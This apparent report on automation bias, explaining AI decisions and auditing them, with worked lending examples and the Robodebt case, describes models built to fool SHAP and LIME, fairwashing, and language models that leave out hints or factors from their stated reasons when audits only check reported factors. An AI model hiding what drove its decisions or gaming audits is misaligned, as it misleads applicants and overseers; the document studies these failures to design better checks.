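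More surprisingly, recruiters with the better AI got 74% of decisions right, when accepting all its advice would have got 85% right. Because each decision was a yes or a no, we can estimate from the averages how often recruiters overrode the AI and how often they were right to. In every 100 applications, they overrode the better AI about 26 times, correcting about 8 of its 15 mistakes but changing about 18 right answers to wrong ones. They overrode the weaker AI about 47 times, and seem to have corrected nearly all of its 25 mistakes but changed almost as many right answers to wrong ones. These estimates are rough because the averages are rounded, but they suggest that the recruiters' main problem was telling good advice from bad.

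Dell'Acqua also offers a simple theoretical model of why people stop checking AI outputs. Suppose a right decision is worth $1 to a loan officer, and a careful check always finds the right answer but takes effort worth 20 cents to the officer. If the AI is 75% accurate, accepting its output is worth 75 cents on average and checking is worth 80 cents, so the officer checks and gets every decision right. If the AI is 85% accurate, accepting is worth 85 cents, so the officer stops checking and gets 15% of decisions wrong. This choice is sensible for the officer, but the employer may lose far more than $1 from each mistake, in which case it would prefer that the officer check.

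*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a later theoretical result by Bastani and Cachon that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate. For example, if reviewers earn a bonus for each error they catch and value the effort of each check at $2, the bonus must be at least $40 to make checking worthwhile when 5% of outputs are wrong, and at least $200 when 1% are. *Flow-by-Flow* adds that people are disproportionately likely to miss rare errors, so checking very accurate output may cost more than checking mediocre output.

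AI agents carry out many steps on their own, which gives people more to approve. The interview study *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes users who kept prompting without thinking about the content. They skimmed summaries, approved commands they had not examined, and judged the work by whether the agent had finished or the application ran. One participant started checking again after the AI cited an article that did not exist, which the participant said "snapped me out of it". It is unclear how long this renewed attention lasts. In an experiment that researchers describe in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard a poor algorithm's advice over several rounds, even with an explanation of how it worked.

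People may also lose the ability to check a model's outputs. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites research in which unused skills decayed, cognitive skills faster than physical ones. An officer who assessed loans for ten years before the lender adopted a model can probably still spot an unusual file, but a colleague who has only seen files with a score attached may never learn how.

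### What gets people to check

The effort required to override a model affects whether people do so. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work. The lender's 15-minute override form creates the same problem. Participants with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer errors.

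Evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automated advice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites earlier studies in which complex tasks and time pressure may have increased reliance. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, although it may have made the resulting errors worse. The experiment produced few cases of automation bias, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

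De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite research in which people showed less automation bias when they had to answer to others for their decisions. This accountability probably helps most when people must show how they checked every file, instead of justifying only their overrides.

Organisations could also have people decide before they see the model's output. The HBS AI Institute suggests interfaces that get people to engage with a case before the recommendation appears, but Dell'Acqua's experiment did not test this. Even if deciding first does not change people's final decisions, a recorded first answer shows when someone gave up a correct judgement for the model's wrong one, and when the output led them to correct a mistake.

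Researchers have had some success with warnings about particular cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark score, and a traffic light and accuracy rating for each case. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

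That is a useful gain, but the physicians may have been deferring to the traffic light instead of to ChatGPT. A better test would include wrong lights as well as wrong advice. The trial also can't show whether the benchmark score contributed to the gain, because the same physicians received both the score and the light.

Some participants in the hiring experiment took an implicit association test before they chose candidates. The test uses reaction times to measure unconscious links, in this case between race and social status. Taking it led participants to select 13% more candidates who went against the stereotype. An employer could try the test cheaply, but it addresses one known bias and wouldn't help anyone notice a missing credit limit.

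### Child-welfare screeners

The best evidence from a working system comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania. Staff on its child-welfare hotline decide which calls an investigator should follow up. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored the risk to the children from 1 to 20. It flagged the highest-risk calls as "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to turn one down.

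De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed 11,802 calls from before and after the change. The county investigated about 45% of them in both periods, but the choice of calls changed. Among those that met the standard for a mandatory flag, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. The rise came in the month the county introduced the tool and lasted through 2017. Such a sudden rise looks more like a response to the new score and the approval rule than the result of staff slowly getting used to deferring, which would probably have raised the share month by month.

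The tool also had a fault that made some of its inputs come through as zero, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. The researchers later recalculated the scores, which let them see how staff who didn't know about the fault had treated the wrong ones.

Staff overrode 34% of all mandatory flags and 43% of the wrong ones. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent investigators to almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. These seem to have been good decisions, since investigators opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, but for only 15% of the others they visited in that range.

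"Wrong" here means that the displayed score differed from the model's correct calculation. A child with a lower corrected score might still have needed a visit, so following 57% of the wrong flags doesn't mean staff made a mistake 57% of the time. But staff were worse at catching scores that were too high. Outside the top range, they investigated calls with these scores about as often as correctly scored ones, which may have put some families through a needless investigation.

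De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the staff's success. The staff had heard the call and could open the original records, where the missing data were still correct, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. The tool gave them only a score. An explanation, whether or not it was faithful to the model, might have exposed the fault or persuaded staff not to look at the records.

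*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research in which Allegheny screeners had received little information about how the tool worked and considered it unreliable. They played a game together to learn more about it. General distrust could explain why they overrode a third of the flags, but not why they overrode mistaken flags more often than correct ones, which takes some ability to tell them apart. Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) found that racial and socioeconomic disparities were substantially smaller in the staff's decisions than they would have been under the algorithm alone.

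Two later experiments show that staff can use a score well without always following it. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomised 4,681 referrals at another US agency. For some families, teams of about five social workers could consult a risk score, and they did so in at least 73% of decisions. Children in those families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Grimon and Mills estimate that doing so would have produced worse results, but they had to rely on modelling because the agency could not legally let the algorithm decide alone.

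Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo's *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* examines 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. When supervisors saw a risk score, they arranged more services and foster care for the children at highest risk and changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell. In both trials, staff kept their discretion and children seem to have benefited. But both trials compared having a score with having none, so neither shows what staff would do with a faulty score.

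### Judges and clinics

Judges also depart from risk scores, but not always for good reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues review research on US courts that adopted risk tools to help decide whom to keep in jail before trial. Jail populations fell less than expected or not at all, largely because some judges followed the tools much more than others. In Kentucky, judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones, which widened the racial gap. A single override rate for all judges would hide both patterns.

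A Maryland study comes closer to the Allegheny test because some of the sentencing recommendations judges received contained human errors. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but for violent offences they were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too low.

Medicine needs more evidence of this kind. The diagnostic trials used written cases that physicians finished in a little over an hour, so they can't show whether doctors override a system less after a year of using it, when any routine would have had time to form.

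### Telling trust from deference

How often people agree with a model is an imperfect measure of deference, though many studies and managers use it. The parole experiment *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), for example, uses the agreement rate to measure automation bias. Agreeing with a model that is always right is not a mistake, and high agreement can also come from pressure, such as the targets for matching a model that some US health insurers allegedly set.

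Suppose the invented lender has two offices. Each receives 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and each accepts 960.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations accepted | 960 | 960 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 35 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 5 of 950 | 36 of 950 |
| Wrong decisions in the end | 20 | 82 |

Both offices agree with the model 96% of the time. Office A cuts the number of mistakes from 50 to 20, while Office B raises it to 82 and would make fewer mistakes if it accepted every output. To tell the offices apart, the lender needs to know how often staff override outputs it knows are wrong and how often they override outputs it knows are right. *What is Human in Judgment?* takes this approach by counting incorrect advice people followed separately from incorrect advice they rejected.

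Trust is justified when people accept a model's output because they have evidence that the model works on such cases, and would stop if the evidence changed. If they would accept the output regardless of the evidence, deference has become normal. It is therefore also useful to measure whether people respond to a change in the model's quality. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study followed the 85% accurate AI more than the 75% accurate one, which is a sign of justified trust even though they used both poorly. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed fair and discriminatory advice equally, despite the warning.

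Normalisation happens over time, so the lender would have to repeat the test, for instance by planting 50 faulty applications in each office every six months. If officers caught 60% of the faults at first and 40% a year later, the fall would be about twice what chance would typically produce. If officers also agreed with the model more often that year but the model had not become more accurate, the lender would have good evidence that they were deferring out of habit. If officers still caught 60%, the extra agreement would be much less worrying.

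System logs of how long officers spend on a file and which records they open can add to this. Time alone proves little, because the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study took longer with the weaker AI and still changed many right answers to wrong ones.

All of this depends on knowing the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, notes that overseers must also protect fundamental rights, where people disagree about the correct outcome and may change their minds. In hiring, for example, the AI's provider and the employer could have different views of fairness. The paper concludes that expert testimony is the only workable way to prove automation bias for now. That seems too pessimistic for factual errors, which an organisation can plant to test whether staff notice them. For questions of fairness, it could copy the hiring experiment and compare the choices of staff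 who see the recommendations with those of staff who don't.

### Who held the other roles

None of these studies varied who held the policy or assurance role. In the laboratory studies, researchers varied the advice, the warnings or the effort needed to override the model, but they set the model's purpose and checked the results themselves. The child-welfare trials compared decisions made with and without a score within an agency's existing structure. The link between combining these roles and routinely deferring to a model is therefore an inference.

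It is reasonable to infer that operational, policy and assurance roles should be separate. Someone has to decide how much work it takes to override the model, and if an operations manager with a backlog decides, agreeing with it is likely to become the quick option. Someone also has to find out whether staff catch wrong outputs. The Allegheny screeners couldn't have measured this themselves, because they didn't know which scores were wrong. A manager judged on speed has little reason to test staff with planted errors, which slow everyone down.

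In its guidance on human oversight, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a person to an automated decision doesn't ensure better outcomes. It says human judgement is useful at the design stage, during monitoring and in audits after the decision. These stages roughly match the work of the policy, operations and assurance roles, but the guidance is advice, not a test of who should do each job.

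An employer with 40 similar branches could test whether merging the policy and review roles leads people to stop checking the model's outputs. In ten branches, the local manager would both set the override procedure and review past cases. In another ten, a separate policy team would set the procedure and the manager would still review cases. In a third ten, the manager would set the procedure and a separate reviewer would review cases. The last ten would have both a separate policy team and a separate reviewer. Every branch would use the same model and receive the same planted errors for a year. If staff caught fewer errors over time only where the manager did both jobs, the employer would have direct evidence that merging the roles has this effect.

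## Who should check a model's explanations

The invented lender's refusal letter gave high use of available credit as the main reason, which accurately described the model but not the applicant. The operations staff who configure a model usually also choose how to explain it, and other reasonable settings could have produced a different letter for the same refusal. Someone outside operations therefore needs to check a sample of explanations. The best check is to change the inputs and rerun the model, which requires access to the model and its logs.

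### Three ways to explain one refusal

A feature attribution divides a model's score among its inputs. Two common methods are SHAP and LIME. SHAP divides up the difference between the applicant's score and the average score of a reference group. LIME makes many altered copies of the application, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results.

Suppose the lender's model is simple enough to work out SHAP values by hand. Each percentage point of credit use takes half a point off the score, and each year in the current job adds four points. The applicant's file shows credit use of 90% and one year in the job, while the average applicant has 30% and five years. The applicant therefore loses (90 − 30) × 0.5 = 30 points for credit use and (5 − 1) × 4 = 16 points for time in the job, so the letter gives credit use as the main reason.

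A counterfactual describes a change that would have led to a different decision. The applicant scored 588 and needed 600. Either credit use of 66% or three more years in the job would have added the missing 12 points. If each extra $1,000 of income adds two points, $6,000 more income would also have been enough.

All three statements are true of the model, but some are more useful to this applicant than others. The applicant's real credit use was 36%, so they can see that something is wrong if they read that the lender would have approved them at 66%. If they read instead that they needed another $6,000 of income, they may take on extra work and never find out about the missing credit limit.

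A language model can also give reasons in ordinary sentences. If the lender uses it only to turn attributions into a letter, a reviewer can check the letter against the attributions. But if the language model reads the file and recommends a refusal, there may be no attributions to check its reasons against. Its stated reasons are more output from the same model and may leave out whatever drove the recommendation.

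### How settings change the reason

Suppose the operations staff use refused applicants as the reference group, perhaps because they already have that file open. The main reason for the refusal changes, although the model, the applicant and the score are the same:

| Reference group | Average credit use | Average time in job | Points lost for credit use | Points lost for time in job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
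| All applicants | 30% | 5 years | 30 | 16 |
| Refused applicants | 80% | 4 years | 5 | 12 |

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) show the same effect on a small artificial dataset, where changing the reference group moved almost all of the attribution from one input to another. They also show that explanations depend on the method, its settings and the exact model. On a diabetes dataset, two types of model agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could be quite different even when their predictions matched.

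Counterfactuals leave even more room for choice. In a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one type of model also worked for a second type.

Some tools also let the user choose which inputs a counterfactual may mention. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) points out that if a company removes demographic details from the list, its counterfactuals will never reveal discrimination. A lender might do this innocently, leaving age out of its advice to applicants because they can't change it, but the same setting would hide the fact that a model refused people for being old.

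The policy role should approve the explanation method, the reference group and the permitted inputs before the model goes into use, and the lender should log any changes to them as part of the configuration. This would stop staff from picking a convenient reason case by case, but they could still propose a convenient method at the start, so the lender also needs someone to test the results.

### Explanations that mislead on purpose

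In *Fairwashing* (2019), Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues showed that a company could hide an unfair model behind a respectable explanation, and gave the practice its name. Their algorithm searched for short lists of if-then rules that closely matched an unfair model's decisions but looked fairer. A company could then show the rules to an auditor as a description of its model.

A list of rules meant to explain a model can closely match its decisions and still hide a lot of unfairness. Suppose a model refuses 200 of 500 women and 100 of 500 men, while the rules refuse only 100 of those women and the same 100 men. The rules agree with the model on 900 of the 1,000 decisions, which makes them 90% accurate by this measure, but they refuse women and men at the same rate. An auditor could discover the problem by looking only at the 100 disagreements, all of which involve women the model refused.

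In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that an explanation built to make an unfair model look fair can justify later unfair decisions about people the explanation was not built for. The same explanation can also work for other models, so they expect fairwashing to be hard to detect in practice.

Attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP have a different weakness. They run a model on altered copies of an application, and these copies often look unrealistic, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that detected the altered copies. The models discriminated by race or gender on realistic cases but used harmless inputs on the altered copies, so the explanations looked harmless. A reviewer who makes small, plausible changes to real applications should be harder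 to fool.

Explanations can also conflict even when nobody is manipulating them. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, found that popular methods often gave different results about which inputs mattered, in what order and in which direction. Most of the data scientists they interviewed had run into this problem. Most said they either resolved it with a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve it.

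Bordt and colleagues conclude from results like these that an examiner often can't prove a bank chose the wrong explanation for refusing a loan, because a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. Everyone wants the explanation to be right when a developer is debugging a model, but a bank has a reason to choose one that is hard to contest, because the applicant may use it to challenge the refusal. Bordt and colleagues add that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model's decisions directly.

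This is good advice for finding discrimination, but an assurance team at the lender should still check the letters. Applicants can't run the model to check them, and may change jobs or pay down a credit card because of what they read. A reviewer can show that a stated reason made no difference to the decision, though they may not be able to prove that a letter gives the one true reason.

Different explanation methods still give different results. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a credit model on 32,581 loan applications and found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs but ranked them quite differently. The bigger change since this work is that language models now write explanations. Pratama and Tseng gave a small language model the top four factors for an applicant and whether each raised or lowered the risk. In the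 case they audited, its explanation reversed the direction of three of the four.

They link this mistake to unstable attributions. A simpler explanation is that the language model, tiny by current standards, misread the factors' directions in its prompt. One case can't show how often this happens, and a larger model would probably do better. But the prompt already contained the usual precautions, such as a short list of factors and a ban on numerals, and nothing in the system checked the finished text. A lender could cheaply add a program to check that each factor in a letter was on the list and had the right direction.

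### What language models leave out of their reasons

When a language model makes the recommendation itself, researchers often test its stated reasons by asking it a multiple-choice question with and without a hint towards one answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. At the lender, the hint might be a loan officer's comment, "I'd lean towards refusing this one". The model might then recommend refusal and write only about the applicant's debts.

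*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites 2025 tests by Chen and colleagues. When a hint had influenced the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young then tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint, and the rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. When the hint was an answer suggested by the user, models mentioned it only 53.9% of the time, which is worrying for workplaces where staff add their own opinions to the prompt.

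These percentages depend partly on what researchers count as a mention. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The difference between 40% and 90% is therefore real, but a five-point difference between two models may mean little.

A reviewer's findings also depend on which text they read. Many models write out their reasoning before their final answer, but a company may show its staff only the answer. In Young's tests, a keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. A lender that saves only the final recommendation would lose much of the evidence its reviewers need.

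*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result from testing whether a model's explanations help predict what it will do. The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. For example, a model would decide whether one patient had heart disease and explain why. Five other models then predicted its answer for a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation.

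Mayne and colleagues measured the gain as a share of the largest possible improvement:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30% of the possible improvement. This gain ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models. A model's own explanations also worked better than those written by other models, even stronger ones. It may therefore be best for the model that made the recommendation to draft the reasons and for someone else to test them.

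Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between a car continuing straight, killing four men, and swerving, killing four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although the principle it had given did not mention gender. In a separate task about people's incomes, misleading explanations were related more to education and occupation than to race or sex.

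The two kinds of test measure different things, so their results don't conflict. An explanation can be a good guide to how a model usually treats income and still leave out the loan officer's comment that decided this case. The prediction test is closer to what applicants need from a letter, and the hint test to what a reviewer is looking for. Neither test used real loan decisions, and both used older models.

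Buyers can't easily get better figures from model developers. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) found in their November review that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of tests of whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. Outsiders can't reproduce the results developers do report unless they can see the raw reasoning.

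### An independent review

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three tools that might be used to check a model's reasons by reading its internal activity. They used two fairly small models and had an AI agent predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. The agent predicted no better with the tools than by reading the conversation alone, although the tools had helped in earlier studies where researchers had planted hidden behaviours in a model.

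Editing the prompt and running the model again was much more informative. The model Gemma 3 misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers changed two names in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. A reviewer can test a refusal letter the same way without knowing how the model works inside. The review has six steps.

Assurance staff begin by drawing the sample themselves from the complete log of decisions, including records with empty fields. If 5% of letters give a reason that made no difference to the decision, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one such letter. Operations staff can help find the files but shouldn't choose them.

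The reviewer then reruns each case on the logged version of the model, with the same inputs and settings. For the applicant with the missing credit limit, the score should again be 588. If it is 602, either the log is incomplete or the model has changed, and the reviewer can't yet judge the letter. A language model's answers vary between runs, so the reviewer should run each case about 30 times and record how often the model recommends refusal.

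The next test, and the main one, is to change the factor given in the letter and see whether the output changes. Lowering credit use from 90% to the average of 30% raises the score from 588 to 618, so this letter passes. Suppose instead that a language model recommends refusal in 24 of 30 runs and gives short employment as the reason. If it still recommends refusal in 22 of 30 runs when the employment record is changed to a long one, the stated reason probably had little effect.

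Reviewers should also change factors that the letter leaves out. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Suppose changing an applicant's job history alters the recommendation half the time, so an honest report of its influence is 0.5. A reviewer who estimates this from three reruns can only get 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, so even the honest report will not exactly match the estimate. If the penalty is the squared error, the honest report receives an average penalty of 0.083 whenever the reviewer checks that factor.

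If reviewers check only the factors reported as important, reporting that a factor had zero influence avoids the penalty. If they check a random 40% of all factors, the average penalty is 0.033 for an honest report and 0.133 for a false zero. Zhang and colleagues told five commercial language models how their reports would earn or lose points. The models almost always left factors out under the first rule and reported them truthfully under the second. Staff who write letters could also learn to leave out reasons if reviewers check only the reasons they gave.

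The reviewer should always test some factors that would be unlawful or embarrassing to rely on. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for factors that shift decisions on loans, hiring and university admissions but never appear in the model's reasoning. The search uses a stricter statistical threshold when it tests more factors, because testing 100 factors that have no effect at the usual 5% level would produce about five false alarms on average.

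Changing one factor at a time can also miss a factor that matters. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with two missed payments or with debts above half their income. The lender would still refuse an applicant with both problems if only one were removed, so testing each separately makes both look irrelevant. When a stated reason seems to make no difference, the reviewer should change it together with the other likely reasons before calling the letter false.

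Comparing explanation methods is a useful fourth step, mainly for warning of problems. If SHAP and LIME differ on whether a factor helped or hurt the applicant, the lender should hold the letter until someone has tested that factor. If they differ only on how the factors rank, the lender can list the factors in the letter but shouldn't call one of them the main reason. Agreement between the methods is weaker evidence, because both would have pointed to credit use for the applicant with the missing limit.

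In the fifth step, the reviewer checks the inputs against original documents and the model's predictions against what happened. Only this step would catch the lender's original mistake. The card statement shows the missing limit, and with that limit included, the applicant would have scored 615 and got the loan. Repayment records can show whether approved borrowers with high credit use default more often.

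Finally, the reviewer should report to someone who can halt the model's use and who did not choose its settings. At the lender, that person should not be the head of credit risk. The policy role can decide in advance what triggers a halt, such as more than three false reasons among 60 letters. The response should depend on the fault. If the decisions are sound but the wording is wrong, the lender can correct the letters and keep the model running. If missing credit limits are causing refusals, it should stop those refusals and reopen past ones.

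Testing of this kind has become cheap. Karvonen and colleagues put the computing cost of investigating one behaviour at $1 to $2, which covers 5 to 15 edits with repeated runs. At that price, 60 letters would cost $60 to $120, plus the reviewer's time. Access is more likely to be the obstacle:

| Step | What the reviewer needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the sample | The complete decision log | Operations or the supplier chooses the cases |
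| Rerun the case | The logged settings and the same version of the model | Fails |
| Change the factors | The ability to run the model on edited inputs | Fails, though similar past cases give weaker evidence |
| Compare methods | The ability to run the model many times | Fails, unless someone saved several explanations |
| Check inputs and outcomes | Original documents and repayment records | Still works without the model, but not without the records |
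| Report to someone who can halt use | A route to that person | Findings may change nothing |

A reviewer who has the logs but not the model can look for pairs of past applicants who differed in only one or two respects. If people with 90% credit use got the same decisions as otherwise similar people with 30%, that is some evidence against the letter's claim that high credit use led to the refusal. Such pairs may be rare, and the applicants may differ in ways the logs don't record.

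The other common workaround is to train a stand-in that imitates the hidden model and then explain the stand-in. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) tests this by repeating an audit of Amazon's product recommendations by the news site The Markup. Several stand-ins predicted the recommendations about equally well, but SHAP and LIME gave different explanations for different stand-ins. A stand-in can be useful for deciding what to ask a supplier, but it is poor evidence that a particular letter is true.

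### The UK guidance

The UK ICO's *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI* sets out who should help to explain a decision that an AI system supports. The product manager defines what explanations the system must provide and manages the system throughout its life. The development team builds and tests the model and extracts explanations from it. An "implementer", such as a loan officer, uses these explanations with other evidence to reach a decision. Compliance staff check that the organisation follows the law and its own policies, and senior management has overall responsibility.

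This list of contributors is sensible, but it does not separate the people who produce explanations from those who check them. The development team tests the model and extracts the explanations. The ICO suggests that compliance staff and senior managers get assurances about explanations from the product manager, who is responsible for the system and may have a stake in it. It also accepts that one or two people may hold several roles in a small organisation. An external audit, for example by the ICO, could provide an independent check, but an organisation could follow the guidance for years without being audited.

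The ICO says an organisation that buys an AI system still has primary responsibility for making sure the system can produce a suitable explanation. If the system is hard to explain, the ICO says the buyer may need another model alongside it. This second model could bring back the problem with stand-ins, so the buyer should also ask for the right to rerun past cases on the supplier's model. The guidance is under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act and may change.

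### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

EU law gives people a stronger way to get the real reasons for a decision. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the legal blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the customer's score was in fact good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation by failing to give the customer meaningful information about the logic involved in the assessment. The court that had to enforce this ruling then asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) what information the company had to provide.

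The Court ruled on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their personal data the company used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to give a counterfactual, telling the person how far different data would have changed the result.

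The words "actually applied" should rule out a fairwashed set of rules, since the company never used those rules in its decisions. The same objection would apply to an explanation from a stand-in model. The Court's suggestion about counterfactuals protects applicants less, because a lender can often choose among dozens of true ones. The invented lender could address this by giving the value it used as well as the change needed: "We recorded your credit use as 90%. At 66% or below, we would have approved the loan." The applicant could then spot the mistake without knowing anything about the model.

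*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025) also affects who can check an explanation. Since the SCHUFA ruling, a credit bureau whose score largely determines a lender's decision may itself have to give people an explanation. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a bureau that claims trade-secret protection must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the bureau's interests against the person's. National law can't automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The judgment's headnote also lists verifying the accuracy of the information among the issues in the case.

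An authority or court could therefore compare what a company told a customer with how it reached its decision. But this happens only after someone disputes a refusal, and an applicant whose letter gives a plausible reason may never think to dispute it. The lender's own reviewers can sample from all the letters, including those that nobody has questioned.

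## How three separate bodies failed to stop Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a simple formula to decide that welfare recipients owed it money. The formula was often wrong and did not comply with the law. The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, known as Robodebt. The Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and legislation, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, examined the scheme in 2017. Officials at Social Services warned that the formula conflicted with the law before the scheme began, and lawyers in the Ombudsman's office reached the same conclusion two years later, but the scheme continued until 2019.

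Robodebt used a fixed calculation rather than AI, but the three bodies roughly held the operations, policy and assurance roles. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined thousands of internal documents, so the evidence of who knew what is unusually good. The formula was much simpler than an AI model, so complexity can't explain why the checks failed.

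### The calculation

Australian law bases welfare payments on what a person earns in each fortnight. Robodebt took a person's income for the year from tax office data, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the system treated the difference as possible undeclared income.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then earns nothing and claims benefits in the other 13. They report all of this correctly.

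| | Actual pay | Averaged pay | Apparent undeclared income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each fortnight with work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | None |
| Each fortnight without work | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Whole year | A$26,000 | A$26,000 | A$13,000 |

The yearly totals match, but the system infers A$13,000 of undeclared income in the 13 fortnights without work. The alleged debt would be smaller, because benefits usually fall by less than a dollar for each dollar earned. Under a made-up rule that cuts a A$500 payment by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the person would appear to have been overpaid by A$450 in each of those fortnights. They would get a demand for A$5,850 although they owed nothing.

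Averaging gives the right answer for someone with steady pay, but it can also set a debt too low. If a person claimed benefits while earning A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and declared none of it, averaging would count only half of that income. Many people on benefits have casual or occasional work, so large errors were predictable. In a 2021 judgment that the National Anti-Corruption Commission quotes, Justice Murphy of the Federal Court wrote that this "should have been obvious" to the ministers and senior officials in charge.

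Human Services had its own evidence of a problem in December 2014, when its staff recorded that averaging increased debts by about 13%. The increase could have come from a small error for everyone or a very large one for people with irregular work. The department could have found out which by checking a sample of old cases with payslips.

### The checks that Robodebt removed

For more than 30 years, government agencies had averaged a recipient's yearly income only when an investigation left them without enough information. Experienced compliance officers first asked employers for details, talked to the recipient and looked for other records. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, this practice seems to have caused few errors and few, if any, complaints.

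The old process was also slow. Human Services could investigate about 30,000 people a year, while tax data for 2013–14 alone had flagged about 260,000. The new scheme was to cover 866,857 cases in three years, which would have taken about 29 years at the old pace.

Human Services therefore moved the work to the recipients. They would see the tax office's figures online and have to show that they had not under-reported their income, sometimes for work done five years earlier. If someone didn't respond, the system would apply the average and the department would demand the money. In July 2015, staff reported in a draft brief that 60% of people in the pilot had not responded. At that rate, the full scheme would have averaged the income of about 520,000 people without anyone contacting an employer.

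Officials used the phrase averaging "as a last resort" for both the old practice and the new one. In the old process, averaging came after an investigation, whereas under Robodebt it came after a person failed to reply. This looks like normalisation, since a familiar phrase made a large change seem ordinary. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that the staff who designed the scheme believed the two practices were the same in principle.

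The scheme's finances also depended on removing the investigations. Human Services expected to recover A$1.2 billion, or about A$1,400 per case. Its costings assumed automatic averaging, so objecting to averaging meant objecting to the whole business case.

### From a legal warning to Cabinet approval

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November–December 2014 | Social Services staff advise that averaging conflicts, or may conflict, with the law |
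| March 2015 | A Cabinet committee approves the scheme |
| April 2017 | The Ombudsman finds that the scheme meets legal requirements |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that parts of the averaging process do not comply with the law |
| November 2019 | The government stops raising debts from averages alone |
| July 2023 | The Royal Commission reports |
| March 2026 | The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports |

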